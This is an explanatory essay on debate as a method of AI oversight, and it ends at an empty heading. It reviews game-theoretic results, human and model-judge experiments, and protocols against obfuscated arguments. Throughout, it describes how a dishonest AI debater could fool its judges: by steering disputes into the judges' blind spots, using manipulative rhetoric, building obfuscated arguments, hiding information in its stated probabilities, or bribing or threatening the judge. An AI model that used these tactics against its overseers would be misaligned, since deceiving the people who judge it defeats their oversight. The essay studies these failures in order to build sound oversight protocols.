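Proposition 2.4 shows that an uninformative equilibrium exists, but it does not rule out informative ones, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. They cite 2024 experiments by Khan and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues in which competitive debate helped the judge, and suggest that those debaters had reached an informative equilibrium.

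Informative equilibria exist if the debaters may choose their own answers, as in the original proposal by Irving and colleagues. Suppose the judge accepts any answer that both debaters give, and picks the winner by tossing a coin whether they agree or not. Each debater wins half the time whatever it says, so telling the truth is an equilibrium and the judge learns the right answer. But babbling is also an equilibrium, and the reward does not favor truth-telling over it because the debaters win equally often in both.

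When each debater has to defend a fixed answer, as in Chen and colleagues' model, the result is worse for debate than their proof suggests. Suppose a set of responses look alike to the judge before the debate, and the judge has settled on a rule for reaching verdicts. If the debaters can say the same things whether or not a response contains an error, and the judge reacts to their words in the same way, they play the same zero-sum game in both cases. All equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same value, so the debater who argues "error" wins equally often in both cases, and no equilibrium improves the judge's verdicts. If that debater wins 60% of the time and half the responses contain errors, the judge is right about 60% of the faulty responses and 40% of the sound ones. Its overall accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing.

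An informative equilibrium of pure cheap talk therefore cannot explain the successful experiments with fixed sides. Either those debaters were not playing an equilibrium, or their arguments were more than cheap talk. The second explanation is plausible because a judge can check some arguments, such as a quoted passage or a calculation. The debater with the true answer then has arguments that its opponent cannot match, so the game differs depending on which answer is true.

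### Evidence that nobody can fake

Economists have a separate theory for evidence of this kind. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes two traditions. One studies cheap talk, and the other, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom (in *Good News and Bad News*) began in 1981, studies speakers who can withhold information but cannot lie. The "feature debates" of Kovařík and Carey, in which debaters reveal true facts about the world one at a time, belong to the second tradition.

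Suppose a program has a quality score of 1, 2, 3 or 4, each equally likely, and Alice has a certified report of the score. She can show the report or withhold it, but she cannot change it. She wants the judge's estimate to be as high as possible.

If Alice never showed the report, the judge would estimate 2.5, the average. Alice would then do better to show a 3 or a 4. Once the judge expects this, he or she takes silence to mean a 1 or a 2 and lowers the estimate to 1.5. Alice then does better to show a 2 as well, so silence can only mean a 1. Through this process, called unravelling, the judge learns every score even though Alice is biased and has no opponent.

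Unravelling requires the judge to know that Alice has the report. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling stops partway if she might have nothing to show. Suppose she has the report only half the time, and the judge cannot tell when. Silence no longer proves that the score is bad. The judge's estimate after silence settles at about 2.17, so Alice shows a 3 or a 4 and hides a 1 or a 2.

Now Bob joins the debate, and he wants the estimate to be low. The table gives the judge's average squared error in each case. That error would be 1.25 if the judge saw no evidence.

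| Who has the report | What stays hidden | Estimate after silence | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, always | Nothing | 1 | 0 |
| Alice, half the time | Scores of 1 and 2 | 2.17 | 0.85 |
| Alice and Bob together, half the time | Nothing that they have | 2.5 | 0.63 |
| Alice and Bob, each half the time, independently | Low scores that only Alice has and high scores that only Bob has | 2.5 | 0.63 |

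When both debaters have the report, Alice shows the high scores and Bob shows the low ones, so the judge sees everything they know. When each has an independent one-half chance of having it, at least one of them has it in three quarters of cases, but the judge sees it in only half. A rival helps the judge most when it has the evidence the other side wants to hide.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986) found, in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, that a sophisticated decision maker who knows what the parties might be hiding and what they want may not need competition between them at all, as in the table's first row. For an unsophisticated or poorly informed decision maker, competition is not enough in general, but opposed interests help. A naive judge who always estimated 2.5 after silence would overrate the program whenever only Alice had the report and she hid a low score, but not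 if Bob had the same report.

As Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise the result, senders disclose all the evidence that the receiver can verify if, whatever the truth is, at least one sender wants it known. A two-sided debate meets this condition, since one debater always wants the judge to accept the true answer. The judge therefore learns the truth when evidence is verifiable, but learns nothing from cheap talk between debaters with fixed sides. The debaters want the same things in both models, but under cheap talk the one with the false answer can produce equally good evidence.

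Most arguments fall somewhere in between. Suppose a debater can make a certain kind of convincing argument for 90% of true answers and 30% of false ones. If the judge starts at even odds, hearing the argument raises them to three to one in favor of the answer it supports. If training then teaches debaters to make it for 90% of false answers too, the argument no longer carries any information, and the odds should stay even. A judge who keeps trusting the argument will do worse than one who ignores the debate.

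### Misleading a judge with true statements

A judge who can detect every false statement may still end up with a false belief. If listeners expect debaters to exaggerate by ten percentage points, a debater who truthfully reports a 70% chance will leave them believing 60%. One who falsely says 80% will leave them believing the correct figure of 70%.

*Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) studies penalties for these two faults separately. The sender gains when the receiver's estimate is higher, but has to report in an imperfect language. The literally correct report differs from what the sender knows by an error that the receiver cannot see. A literally accurate résumé, for example, can overstate or understate a person's ability. A lying penalty grows with the distance between the report and the literally correct one, and a deception penalty grows with the distance between the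 receiver's resulting belief and the sender's own.

The two penalties have opposite effects. For a sender who knows the truth exactly, and a language whose errors vary as much as the truth does, Bertomeu and Cheynel's formulas give these results:

| Weight on lying | Weight on deception | Average exaggeration | Share of the variation in the truth that the receiver learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 50% |
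| 1 | 4 | 0.81 | 95% |
| 4 | 4 | 0.15 | 72% |

A lying penalty keeps the report close to the literal wording, including the language's errors. A deception penalty gives the sender a reason to correct those errors, even though the corrected report is literally false. The sender also exaggerates more, but the receiver knows by how much and subtracts the exaggeration. Bertomeu and Cheynel find that, among policies that reveal nearly everything, those that burden the sender least combine high deception penalties with some tolerance for lying. They also find that a penalty for reports that are both untrue and deceptive can sustain full revelation with almost no burden on the sender.

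Their receiver understands the sender's incentives perfectly, which a frozen AI judge may not. If the judge doesn't discount the exaggeration, tolerating lies does real harm. A penalty for deception is also harder to apply than one for lying. Checking quotations against a source is enough to penalise some lies, but penalising deception requires comparing what the judge came to believe with what the debater knew.

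An opponent can expose some misleading omissions. If Alice mentions only the nine tests that a program passed, Bob gains by pointing out the tenth, which it failed. He has that incentive only when the omission affects the verdict. Holland and colleagues show that a correct verdict does not determine what else a transcript conveys. If Alice's choice of examples also misleads the judge about some other program, Bob gains nothing by correcting it.

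## How do a judge's limits help the dishonest side?

If debaters can't fake evidence and one of them always wants the truth known, a judge with unlimited time learns the truth. Real judges run out of time and misread the evidence. Kovařík and Carey modeled the effect of limited time when nobody can lie about the facts. Misreading is harder to model, and most of the evidence about it comes from experiments, including two from October 2026.

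### A debate in which nobody can lie

In Kovařík and Carey's general model, two debaters who know the true state of the world choose their answers at the same time and then argue. Afterward, the judge can make one check, such as comparing two restaurants' menus, and then divides the reward. The outcome is the answer of the debater who gets more, and the error is that answer's distance from the truth. A truth-promoting debate has no error in any equilibrium, but Kovařík and Carey also define looser standards that only require the error to stay below some limit, either always or on average.

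The simplest version is the feature debate. The world is a long list of facts, and each fact has a value between 0 and 1, as does the answer to the question. An answer of 0 can stand for "no", 1 for "yes" and anything in between for a probability. Each debater has *N* turns and reveals one true fact per turn. The judge then estimates the answer by averaging it over all the worlds that fit the 2*N* revealed facts. A debater's payoff is the distance from its opponent's answer to this estimate, minus the distance from its own. If the estimate is 0.7, a debater who answered 0.9 is off by 0.2 and an opponent who answered 0.2 is off by 0.5, so the first debater's payoff is 0.3.

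One debater wants the estimate to be higher and the other wants it lower, and speaking last is an advantage. Suppose that with perfect play the estimate ends at 0.4 if the debater who wants it low speaks last, and at 0.6 if the other one does. Kovařík and Carey prove that when a coin toss decides who starts, the best answers are exactly those between 0.4 and 0.6. A debater's expected payoff is its opponent's distance from this range minus its own. (Their proof gives half this amount, a slip that doesn't change which answers are best.)

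Any answer outside the range therefore earns less than an answer inside it, whatever the opponent answers. If the truth lies outside the range, answering truthfully is a strictly dominated strategy, provided both debaters then argue as well as they can.

When the question depends on *N* facts or fewer, the range contains only the truth, because either debater can reveal all the relevant facts alone. With *N* + 1 relevant facts, the error can be as large as 1, the maximum, and for some questions it averages 1/2. The two debaters have 2*N* turns between them, but the one with the false answer has no reason to use its turns to reveal relevant facts.

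### Three kinds of question that defeat the truth

Suppose Alice and Bob debate whether a program passes all four of its tests, and each test is as likely to pass as to fail. The program passes them all, so the true answer is 1. Alice answers 1 and Bob answers 0. Each has two turns, so Alice can show only two passes. Bob uses his turns on irrelevant facts, and the judge assigns a 1/4 probability that the other two tests also passed. Bob therefore wins by 1/2. Alice needed four turns to prove her answer, but if Bob had been right, he would have needed only one, to show a failed test.

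Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair. The judge's error is close to its maximum when each fact is unlikely in advance. If each test had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing, a debater who showed every pass but one would leave the judge's estimate at 0.001.

Partial evidence can also be useless to the judge. Suppose three switches are each equally likely to be on or off, and the question is whether an odd number of them are on (an exclusive-or function). All three are on, so the true answer is 1. Seeing two switches doesn't help the judge, because the answer still depends on the third. With two turns each, neither debater can reveal all three switches alone, so either debater can keep the judge's estimate at 1/2. The table shows what a debater earns.

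| | Opponent answers 1 (true) | Opponent answers 1/2 | Opponent answers 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Debater answers 1 (true)** | 0 | −1/2 | 0 |
| **Debater answers 1/2** | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

Answering 1/2 earns half a point more than the truth whatever the other debater answers, so honesty is strictly dominated. In equilibrium both debaters answer 1/2, which is always wrong because the number of switches is either odd or even. If a designer forbade that answer, 1 and 0 would earn the same reward.

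The last kind of question lets a debater stall. Suppose a program's safety depends on three facts, which Alice can normally establish in three turns. The program's log also contains two entries that look like signs of a fatal fault but have innocent explanations, and they are so unusual that the judge doesn't allow for them in advance. When Bob points to one, the judge's estimate that the program is safe drops to almost zero until Alice spends a turn explaining the entry. She now needs five turns, and with four she has to leave something out. If each explanation took four turns, she would need eleven to withstand two of Bob's turns. This problem differs from that of a flaw neither debater can find, because Alice knows the explanations and lacks only the time to give them.

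### The last word as a warning sign

A small change to the switches produces a debate that the last speaker always wins. Suppose there are five switches, each with a 1% chance of being on, and all five are on. Each time a debater reveals a switch, the judge assumes that the rest are off, changes sides, and is nearly certain of the new answer. With two turns each, the final estimate is about 0.03 if the debater who wants it low speaks last, and about 0.96 if the other debater does.

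When both answers lie in the range of best answers, the last speaker wins by the distance between them. Tossing a coin for the order makes this fair to the debaters, but it doesn't help the judge, because both ends of the range are equally good answers for a debater and the truth can't be close to both. The worst-case error is therefore at least half the width of the range, or about 0.47 in this example. Kovařík and Carey suggest reversing the order of speakers as a test. If the payoffs change a lot, the debate is probably far from truth-promoting.

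Passing the test proves little, however, because an estimate can be the same in either order and still be wrong, as it is with the four software tests and the three switches.

### When a short debate is enough

Limited time does much less harm if each fact is independent evidence, as with the pros and cons of buying a particular car. Each fact then multiplies the odds of the answer being "yes" by an amount that doesn't depend on the other facts. Suppose the judge starts at even odds. Three facts in favor multiply the odds by 8, 4 and 2, and two facts against divide them by 4 and 2. All five give odds of 8 to 1, or a probability of about 89%.

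Both debaters use their strongest facts first. With one turn each, the odds end at 2 to 1 (67%), and with two turns each, at 4 to 1 (80%). With three turns each, the debater arguing "no" runs out of useful facts and the judge reaches the correct 89%. The order of speaking makes no difference, so each length of debate has only one best answer, but with fewer than three turns each, that answer is wrong. For example, with one turn each, a debater who says 89% loses by 0.22 to one who says 67%.

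The judge can also tell when to stop. Suppose the debaters answered 90% and 10%, and after three of five rounds the odds are 10 to 1 in favor of "yes". If the third fact against "yes" only halved the odds, the last two can at most divide them by four, to 2.5 to 1, so they can't change the winner.

Short debates also work when each fact matters much less than the one before. Suppose the first fact can change the answer by at most 1/2, the second by at most 1/4, and so on, and debaters reveal one binary digit of a fact at a time. The error is then at most 0.19 after 10 rounds and 0.04 after 28, by the calculation in Kovařík and Carey's proof.

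### What this judge doesn't notice

Kovařík and Carey's judge updates correctly on each fact but ignores the debater's reasons for choosing it. A judge who considered those reasons would do better on the four software tests. Bob could have won at once by showing a failed test, so if he knows all the results and shows no failure, every test passed. This is the unravelling argument again, and it means that some of the harm in these examples comes from the judge's naivety rather than the shortage of time. The inference is only as reliable as the judge's knowledge of what Bob knows, because a model that overlooked a failed test would also show no failure.

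Feature debate also leaves out broad claims that the opponent has to contest, which were supposed to save time in the original proposal by Irving and colleagues. Its debaters can only reveal individual facts. If Alice could say that all four tests passed, Bob would have to name one that failed, and the judge could check that one. Kovařík and Carey consider such claims critical to the success of debate. They suggest modelling them with a network of connected claims, in which a debater's earlier statements limit what it can say later.

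### Steering towards a blind spot

Extra time doesn't help a judge who draws the wrong conclusion from the evidence. Kovařík and Carey propose modelling such a judge as having mistaken initial beliefs, and warn that behavior that occurs only in the worst case in their examples might then become normal. They also mention tactics the model doesn't include, such as bribing or threatening the judge. A threat can work even if the debater can't carry it out, as long as the judge believes it.

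In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, argued that debaters can exploit a judge's systematic errors by steering the argument towards topics the judge tends to get wrong. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time on most claims but only 30% of the time on claims that involve combining probabilities, which make up one claim in five. The judge's average accuracy is then 70%, so the honest side would win 70% of debates that ended on a randomly chosen claim. But debates narrow down to one disputed point, and the debaters influence which point that is. If the dishonest side can always steer the dispute to a claim that involves combining probabilities, the honest side wins only 30% of the time. An honest opponent will try to steer elsewhere, so the result depends on how much control each debater has over the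 subject.

Models can learn to exploit a judge's errors during training, as Kenton and colleagues saw when they trained a single model on a judge's rewards. Supporters of debate acknowledge this difficulty in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which lists good human input as one of the conditions for debate's reward to match what developers want. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, count biased judgment and limited attention among five bottlenecks in human supervision.

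### How far rhetoric moves human judges

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) measured how much a debater can gain by exploiting people's biases. They used four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect whom readers of the story had tended to blame. Both were told to keep to the facts of the story. In 64 of the 68 debates, one side argued in a style meant to exploit a bias, by dwelling on information the judge had seen early on, committing logical fallacies, using jargon or arguing at greater length. The debater accusing the culprit used this style in half of those debates, and the debater accusing the innocent suspect used it in the rest.

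The researchers analysed verdicts from 369 people, each of whom judged one debate and earned a bonus for identifying the culprit. The manipulative styles raised a side's share of the verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for individual styles ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant alone. Only 30% of people correctly identified the manipulative side, and they chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

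These styles helped whichever side used them, so they don't inherently favor falsehood. An honest debater may speak at length or use technical terms, but it can't knowingly use a fallacy. If fallacies win votes, this restriction can give a dishonest opponent an advantage.

The design used by Liu and colleagues probably made manipulation look more effective than it would be in an open debate. They kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six model judges in the intended direction and none in the other. They also reused the opponent's speeches from the unmanipulated version, so the opponent never answered the fallacies or the jargon, and the case for debate depends on such answers. However, the manipulative models were only following instructions, and a model trained against human judges might find more effective tactics.

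Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This reverses the last-mover advantage in feature debate, although Kovařík and Carey had noted that first impressions could favor the opening speaker. But the evidence for an order effect is weak because the speaking order never varied within a story. The truthful side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, which may have been harder. If the two groups were about equal in size, judges were right about 52% of the time overall, barely better than guessing.

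### Evidence that debate corrects people

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports more encouraging results for human judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. One false statement about American aviation policy fitted the belief that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the opposing statements over three rounds, in turns of at most 100 words. Both copies wrote at the same time in each round, so neither spoke last.

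Each of the 507 human judges took part in one of five set-ups. Roughly half started with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a false one. Among those who read a debate and then judged the statements alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 of 92 people) to 57.6% (53 of 92). In a comparison set-up called consultancy, where a single model argued for one statement and answered the judge's questions, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. A third group read a debate and then answered a different question about the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance.

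Part of the headline gain comes from the low starting point, since judges who forgot everything and guessed would have improved from 41% to 50%. With only 92 people, a final accuracy of 57.6% could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues have firmer evidence from a larger pool, which adds people who read a debate and gave a verdict before discussing it in groups. Judges in this pool were 61.3% accurate, and the 28% who reported the most confidence were 75.0% accurate.

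### Why the two studies point in different directions

Carro and colleagues conclude that debate is a promising way for people to supervise AI, while Liu and colleagues conclude that biases compromise it. Their measurements conflict less than these conclusions suggest. Carro and colleagues compared people's judgments before and after a debate, but didn't tell either debater to exploit biases. Liu and colleagues compared manipulated debates with plain ones, but had no group judge the case without a debate, so their result can't show whether reading a debate helped or hurt.

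The studies differ mainly in how often people judged correctly after a debate, about 61% of the time in one and perhaps 52% in the other. The questions probably account for much of this difference. Carro and colleagues' judges knew little about the topics, so the model defending the truth could tell them things they didn't know. In the detective stories, both debaters drew on the same small set of facts, and the dishonest debater accused a suspect who had already misled many readers. Judges who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the other judges who gave explanations, which suggests that the truthful side won more easily when it could point to something concrete.

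The judges' starting beliefs also matter. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, had 192 people answer difficult questions with help from a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time. Showing them arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. People who start by trusting a mostly reliable model are usually right already, so a debate has fewer mistakes to correct and more chances to mislead them. Carro and colleagues chose their judges so that about half started out wrong, which left more room for improvement.

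Based on both studies, the honest side's advantage seems real but small. If a manipulative style gained the false side 8.6 percentage points in Carro and colleagues' debates, the judges' accuracy would fall from 61.3% to about 53%. Neither study tested this directly, since their tasks differ and neither trained any debaters.

### Model judges

In training, the judge is usually another model. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to several models. The table shows the accuracy of six of them when they were given no instructions about what to believe.

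| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma, a small open model, are statistically significant. Gemma answered nearly three quarters of the questions correctly on its own, but did no better than chance when given both sides' arguments. A debater training against such a judge would gain nothing by defending the truth.

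Most of the other models probably knew the facts from their training, so they had little to learn. To imitate human judges with mistaken beliefs, Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold a false view of the topic. Under these instructions, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%. They had also told these models to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough, so the scores may partly reflect how each model weighed two conflicting instructions.

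Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the debaters are somewhat more capable than the judge, but not so capable that the judge can't evaluate their arguments. This may explain the results for Gemma and Claude Sonnet 4, but people benefited even though the gap between them and the debaters was presumably the largest. How a judge uses an argument may matter more than the size of the gap. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about experiments with code and logic problems, recommends testing whether a judge treats a critique as a reason to check the answer or simply believes it, which would leave the judge with no protection against a fluent liar.

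### Juries

Voudouris suggests having a jury decide each debate. The argument goes back to the eighteenth-century Condorcet jury theorem. If each juror is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of seven is right 87% of the time. But if a shared blind spot means each juror is right only 30% of the time, a majority of seven is right just 13% of the time, which is worse than a single juror.

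Suppose again that each judge is right 80% of the time on most claims, but only 30% of the time on claims in their blind spot. If all seven jurors share a blind spot, a dishonest debater who steers the argument there will win 87% of the time. If each juror has a different blind spot, steering the argument into one of them affects only one juror, and the majority is still right 93% of the time. The benefit of a jury therefore depends on choosing jurors who make different mistakes.

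Different models tend to make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models at judging whether answers were correct. The best jury of three was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points better than the best single model, because the strongest judges shared most of their mistakes.

In Carro and colleagues' experiments, increasing a panel of model judges from three to seven brought no significant improvement. Discussion helped only panels that mixed different models and personas. In panels of seven, it raised the accuracy of mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, while uniform panels, made up of copies of one model, got slightly worse. In the uniform panels of seven, a judge in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In the mixed panels, a minority judge gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8%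 of the time. Because the mixed panels varied both models and personas, we can't tell from the experiment which kind of variety helped.

Human juries did a little better than individuals. When Carro and colleagues combined people's verdicts by majority vote, the groups were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 61.3% for individuals. Giving more weight to confident judges raised this to 65.3%, but letting people discuss the debate first did not help. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists voting, confidence weighting and discussion as open questions, and these results are an early answer for debates with no deliberate manipulation. A debater trained against a jury would look for errors its members still share.

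### Allowing for errors nobody can locate

If designers knew which questions people get wrong, they could keep those questions out of debates. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, looks for a rule that works when people answer at most a small fraction ε of questions wrongly and nobody knows which ones.

In his protocol, Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it, and the debate depends on people's answers to simpler questions. Bob may mark up to a fraction ε of all questions and replace people's answers to them with any answers he likes. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that survives every set of replacements Bob could make.

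Suppose ε is 1%, and Alice has three separate arguments, each relying on a different kind of question that makes up 0.5% of the total. Bob can block two of them, and she wins with the third. If she has only one argument, he blocks it and she loses, even if her claim is true. Bob can also correct the mistakes that a false claim relies on, so a dishonest debater can no longer win by exploiting a judge's rare errors.

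Irving points out that the rule has a serious gap because it doesn't specify which questions count towards the total. People might be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters might ask them almost nothing but questions from that 1%. A designer could instead count the questions that come up in debates, but would then have to assume that people are rarely wrong about those, even though clever debaters may have chosen them for their difficulty.

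Bob also can't list all the questions he wants to mark. Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate starts. Whenever a question comes up, Cliff decides whether to reject people's answer to it and is then reset to the saved state so that he can't adapt his choices. A random sample of questions shows whether he rejects too many. Cliff would have to anticipate much of the debate, which may be too hard, and Irving doesn't yet know how to let him work out his choices gradually.

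In a comment on the proposal, Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose ε when many important questions have no known answers to check people's answers against. He also worried that Bob might have too much power. Suppose the judge could consult an infallible source on whether any given computer program ever stops running, and Alice says that a particular program does. Answers relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of all the answers the source could give, so Bob could reject every one of them. Alice would then lose unless she could prove her claim without the source.

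Irving replied that designers could sometimes estimate the error rate by paying for more careful answers from larger teams with more expertise. When they couldn't, they could raise ε until the debates stopped producing useful work, and then lower it a little. He conceded that this second method isn't ideal, since it sets ε by how much protection is possible while the debates stay useful, rather than by how much is needed.

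## Can a liar win by hiding a flaw where nobody can find it?

In most of the debates so far, the honest side knows what is wrong with its opponent's case and only has to get a limited judge to see it. A liar does better if the honest side can't find the flaw either. An obfuscated argument contains a flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate, even if both are sure it is there. The original mathematical case for debate ruled out such arguments by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Since 2023, researchers have designed several protocols that don't need this assumption, but these protocols accept fewer true claims.

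### What unlimited debaters can settle

The mathematical case comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. Irving and colleagues modelled the judge as a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can answer only fairly easy questions. If one agent proposes an answer for the judge to check, the two can handle problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to verify, such as a large sudoku. Each further turn of argument lets the debate handle harder problems. With polynomially many turns, optimal debaters can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, even if it takes an extremely long time.

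Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers. There are 25 primes below 100, but suppose Alice claims there are 26. She also has to say how many are below 50. If she gives the true figure of 15, she is committed to 11 between 50 and 100, where there are only 10. Bob points to that half, Alice splits it again, and after about seven splits she is defending a claim about a single number, for example that 91 is prime. The judge divides 91 by 7 and Bob wins. Each split doubles the range the debate can cover, so 333 splits are enough for all numbers up to 100 digits long.

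The judge has to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits (single yes-or-no symbols) that a judge must inspect. Suppose Alice writes out the result of every step in a computation with a million simple logical steps, and Bob names one she got wrong. The judge reads 20 bits to learn which step Bob named and three more to check it. For every problem that debate can decide, the number of bits grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the question's length.

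This works only if Bob knows where to point. To choose the right half in the prime-counting debate, he has to know how many primes each half contains. The best method that Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 10⁵⁰ steps for numbers of up to 100 digits. A Bob with unlimited computing power could do this, but a real one would have to guess, and Alice gets away with the lie if he guesses wrong at any of the 333 splits.

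### Flaws that experts could not find

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran into this problem in 2020, when they tested debate with people in place of AI models. The debaters argued about physics problems in front of judges who knew less physics. They had already changed the rules to stop liars from dodging questions or shifting the meaning of their words. But a dishonest debater could still give a long argument for a wrong answer in which every step looked plausible and one was false. An equally expert opponent knew the conclusion was wrong but couldn't find the false step. The judge had trouble telling this debate from one in which the long argument was sound and a liar insisted it must contain a mistake somewhere.

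Such arguments are easy to construct. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement A that nobody can settle and that has about an even chance of being true. She then argues that A is true and that A implies F. One of these two claims must be false, but nobody can tell which without settling A. She can support each of them in the same way, which produces four claims, only one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, still with only one false. A judge who checks one claim at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching her. By the threshold *G*/(*G* + *L*), deterring this lie would take a penalty more than 1,023 times as large as the gain from getting away with it.

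The standard example uses factoring. Suppose somebody multiplies two secret primes of about 300 digits each and asks whether the product is prime. The Miller-Rabin test quickly shows that it isn't, without revealing the factors, so both debaters know the answer. Alice nevertheless claims that the number is prime, arguing that nothing between 2 and its square root divides it. She splits this range in half and claims that neither half contains a factor, which she can do without knowing where the factor is. One of the two claims is false, but Bob can't tell which without learning something about the factors, and nobody has published a fast way to find them. As the splitting continues, he would have to guess right about 1,000 times in a row to expose the lie.

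A judge could learn to distrust this argument, because it depends on an enormous search while Bob can offer a short proof based on the Miller-Rabin test. The judge had no similar reason to distrust the physics arguments. A judge who accepts every argument until somebody finds a flaw in it lets obfuscated arguments win, but one who rejects every argument whose opponent insists there is a flaw somewhere also rejects long arguments for true claims.

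### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) makes it impossible to hide a flaw in unwritten steps by requiring Alice to write out her whole argument in steps small enough for a person to check. Bob reads all of it and points to a mistake, and the judge checks only that step, so the number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the argument. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because an honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge needs far less. Honesty wins even against a liar with unlimited computing power, because Bob can find the false step by testing the written steps one at a time.

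Some steps can be matters of opinion. The researchers give the example of a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, which must leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. When Alice leaves out a study, she must state the probability that a person would call it flawed, say 75%. If Bob objects, a group of people examine the study, and Alice wins if close to 75% of them call it flawed. For such judgments, the proof only guarantees that the honest side wins 60% of the time, but repeating the debate and taking the majority result raises that figure.

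Small errors in these probabilities could add up over a long argument. The proof therefore requires that if the probability of every human answer shifts by a small amount, the probability of the conclusion shifts by less than *K* times as much. The number of human answers needed to settle a dispute grows with the square of *K*. Even when *K* is 1, the constants in the published protocol give a fixed but large number, roughly 20 million answers for one disputed step, though mathematicians rarely try to keep such constants small in a proof like this.

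The judge also has to tolerate slight errors in the probabilities Alice states. Holland and colleagues showed that a debater could use this tolerance to pass on hidden information, and they propose a further check for errors that consistently go in the same direction over many rounds.

The main drawback is length. A model that wrote a large software update would have to explain how every part works and why, and answer any plausible criticism in advance. The original form of debate was supposed to avoid this by exploring only the disputed part of an argument. Some knowledge, such as an expert's sense of which approach will work, may also be impossible to justify in writing at a manageable length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether a protocol could do without the full argument and still give the honest side an efficient way to win.

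### Making the prover find the error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* goes back to splitting claims but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Bob only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, and Alice has to find a mistake in his probabilities. In the July 2026 version, a debate works as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, states the probability that the answer is yes. The protocol draws a yes or a no at random with that probability, and Alice earns a small reward if the draw matches her answer.
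2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into a few subclaims that together determine whether it is true.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. These probabilities also imply a new estimate for the original claim.
4. If the new estimate differs from the old one in the direction Alice named, she earns a reward proportional to the difference on average. If it differs in the other direction, she loses that amount.
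5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with that subclaim and Bob's probability for it. Once a claim is simple enough, the judge rules on it, and Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's last probability was from the truth and whether she named the right direction.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains, so the game is zero-sum. The stakes rise from round to round, and the judge's ruling counts most.

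Suppose Alice says that a program is safe because all four of its modules are safe. Both debaters know that the program is unsafe, but neither knows which module is faulty. Bob gives the program a 0% chance of being safe. He then says that exactly one module is faulty and that each is equally likely to be faulty, so each has a 75% chance of being safe. This also implies a 0% chance that the program is safe, so Alice earns nothing by comparing his two estimates.

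Alice now has to pick a module and say which way the 75% is wrong. If she picks one at random and says "too low", she gains 0.25 three times out of four and loses 0.75 the fourth time, which averages zero. Saying "too high" also averages zero. Her false claim therefore gains her nothing on average unless she knows something about the fault that Bob's probabilities don't already reflect. Under the old rules, Bob would have lost three out of four of these debates because he couldn't find the faulty module.

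Whatever strategy Alice uses, there is some Bob whose probabilities she can't tell from the truth on average. The proof constructs him by starting with equal probabilities for everything and correcting them whenever a test Alice could run would reveal a systematic error. A limited number of corrections is enough, so Bob needs only moderately more computing power than Alice. But each correction uses the true answers, which nobody has when the questions are hard. So the proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but it doesn't provide a way to train him.

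The proof also works only if Alice splits each claim into a few subclaims, because Bob has to consider every combination of them. The amount of computation he needs includes a factor of 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten.

### Why an honest prover still wins

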